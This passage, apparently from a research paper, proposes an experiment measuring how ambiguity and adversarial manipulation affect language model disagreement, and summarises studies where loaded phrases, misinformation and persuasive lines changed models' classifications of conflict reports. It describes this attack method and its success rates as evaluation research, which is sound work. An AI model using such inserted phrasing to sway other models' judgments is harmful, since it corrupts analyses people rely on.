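The same experiment could evaluate the tests for ambiguity. Their scores should be higher for ambiguous questions than for settled ones, but should barely change when someone adds an attack. Researchers would need to report ambiguous and contested questions separately, because clarifying a question should resolve the models' disagreement only if the question is ambiguous.

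Some existing studies cover parts of this design. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, for example as battles or attacks on civilians. They added loaded phrases to the reports and counted how often the classification changed. They used only reports with low ambiguity so that ambiguity wouldn't affect the result. Some phrases changed up to 66.7% of classifications in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria. The general-purpose models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Two models trained on African conflict data hardly changed their answers.

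That study covers settled questions, Wang and colleagues' experiment with increasing misinformation covers ambiguous ones, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive lines cover contested ones. Those lines changed only slightly more verdicts than asking again did. The studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so the apparently much larger effect of manipulation on settled questions could have nothing to do with whether the questions were open. None of these results measures disagreement across a panel.
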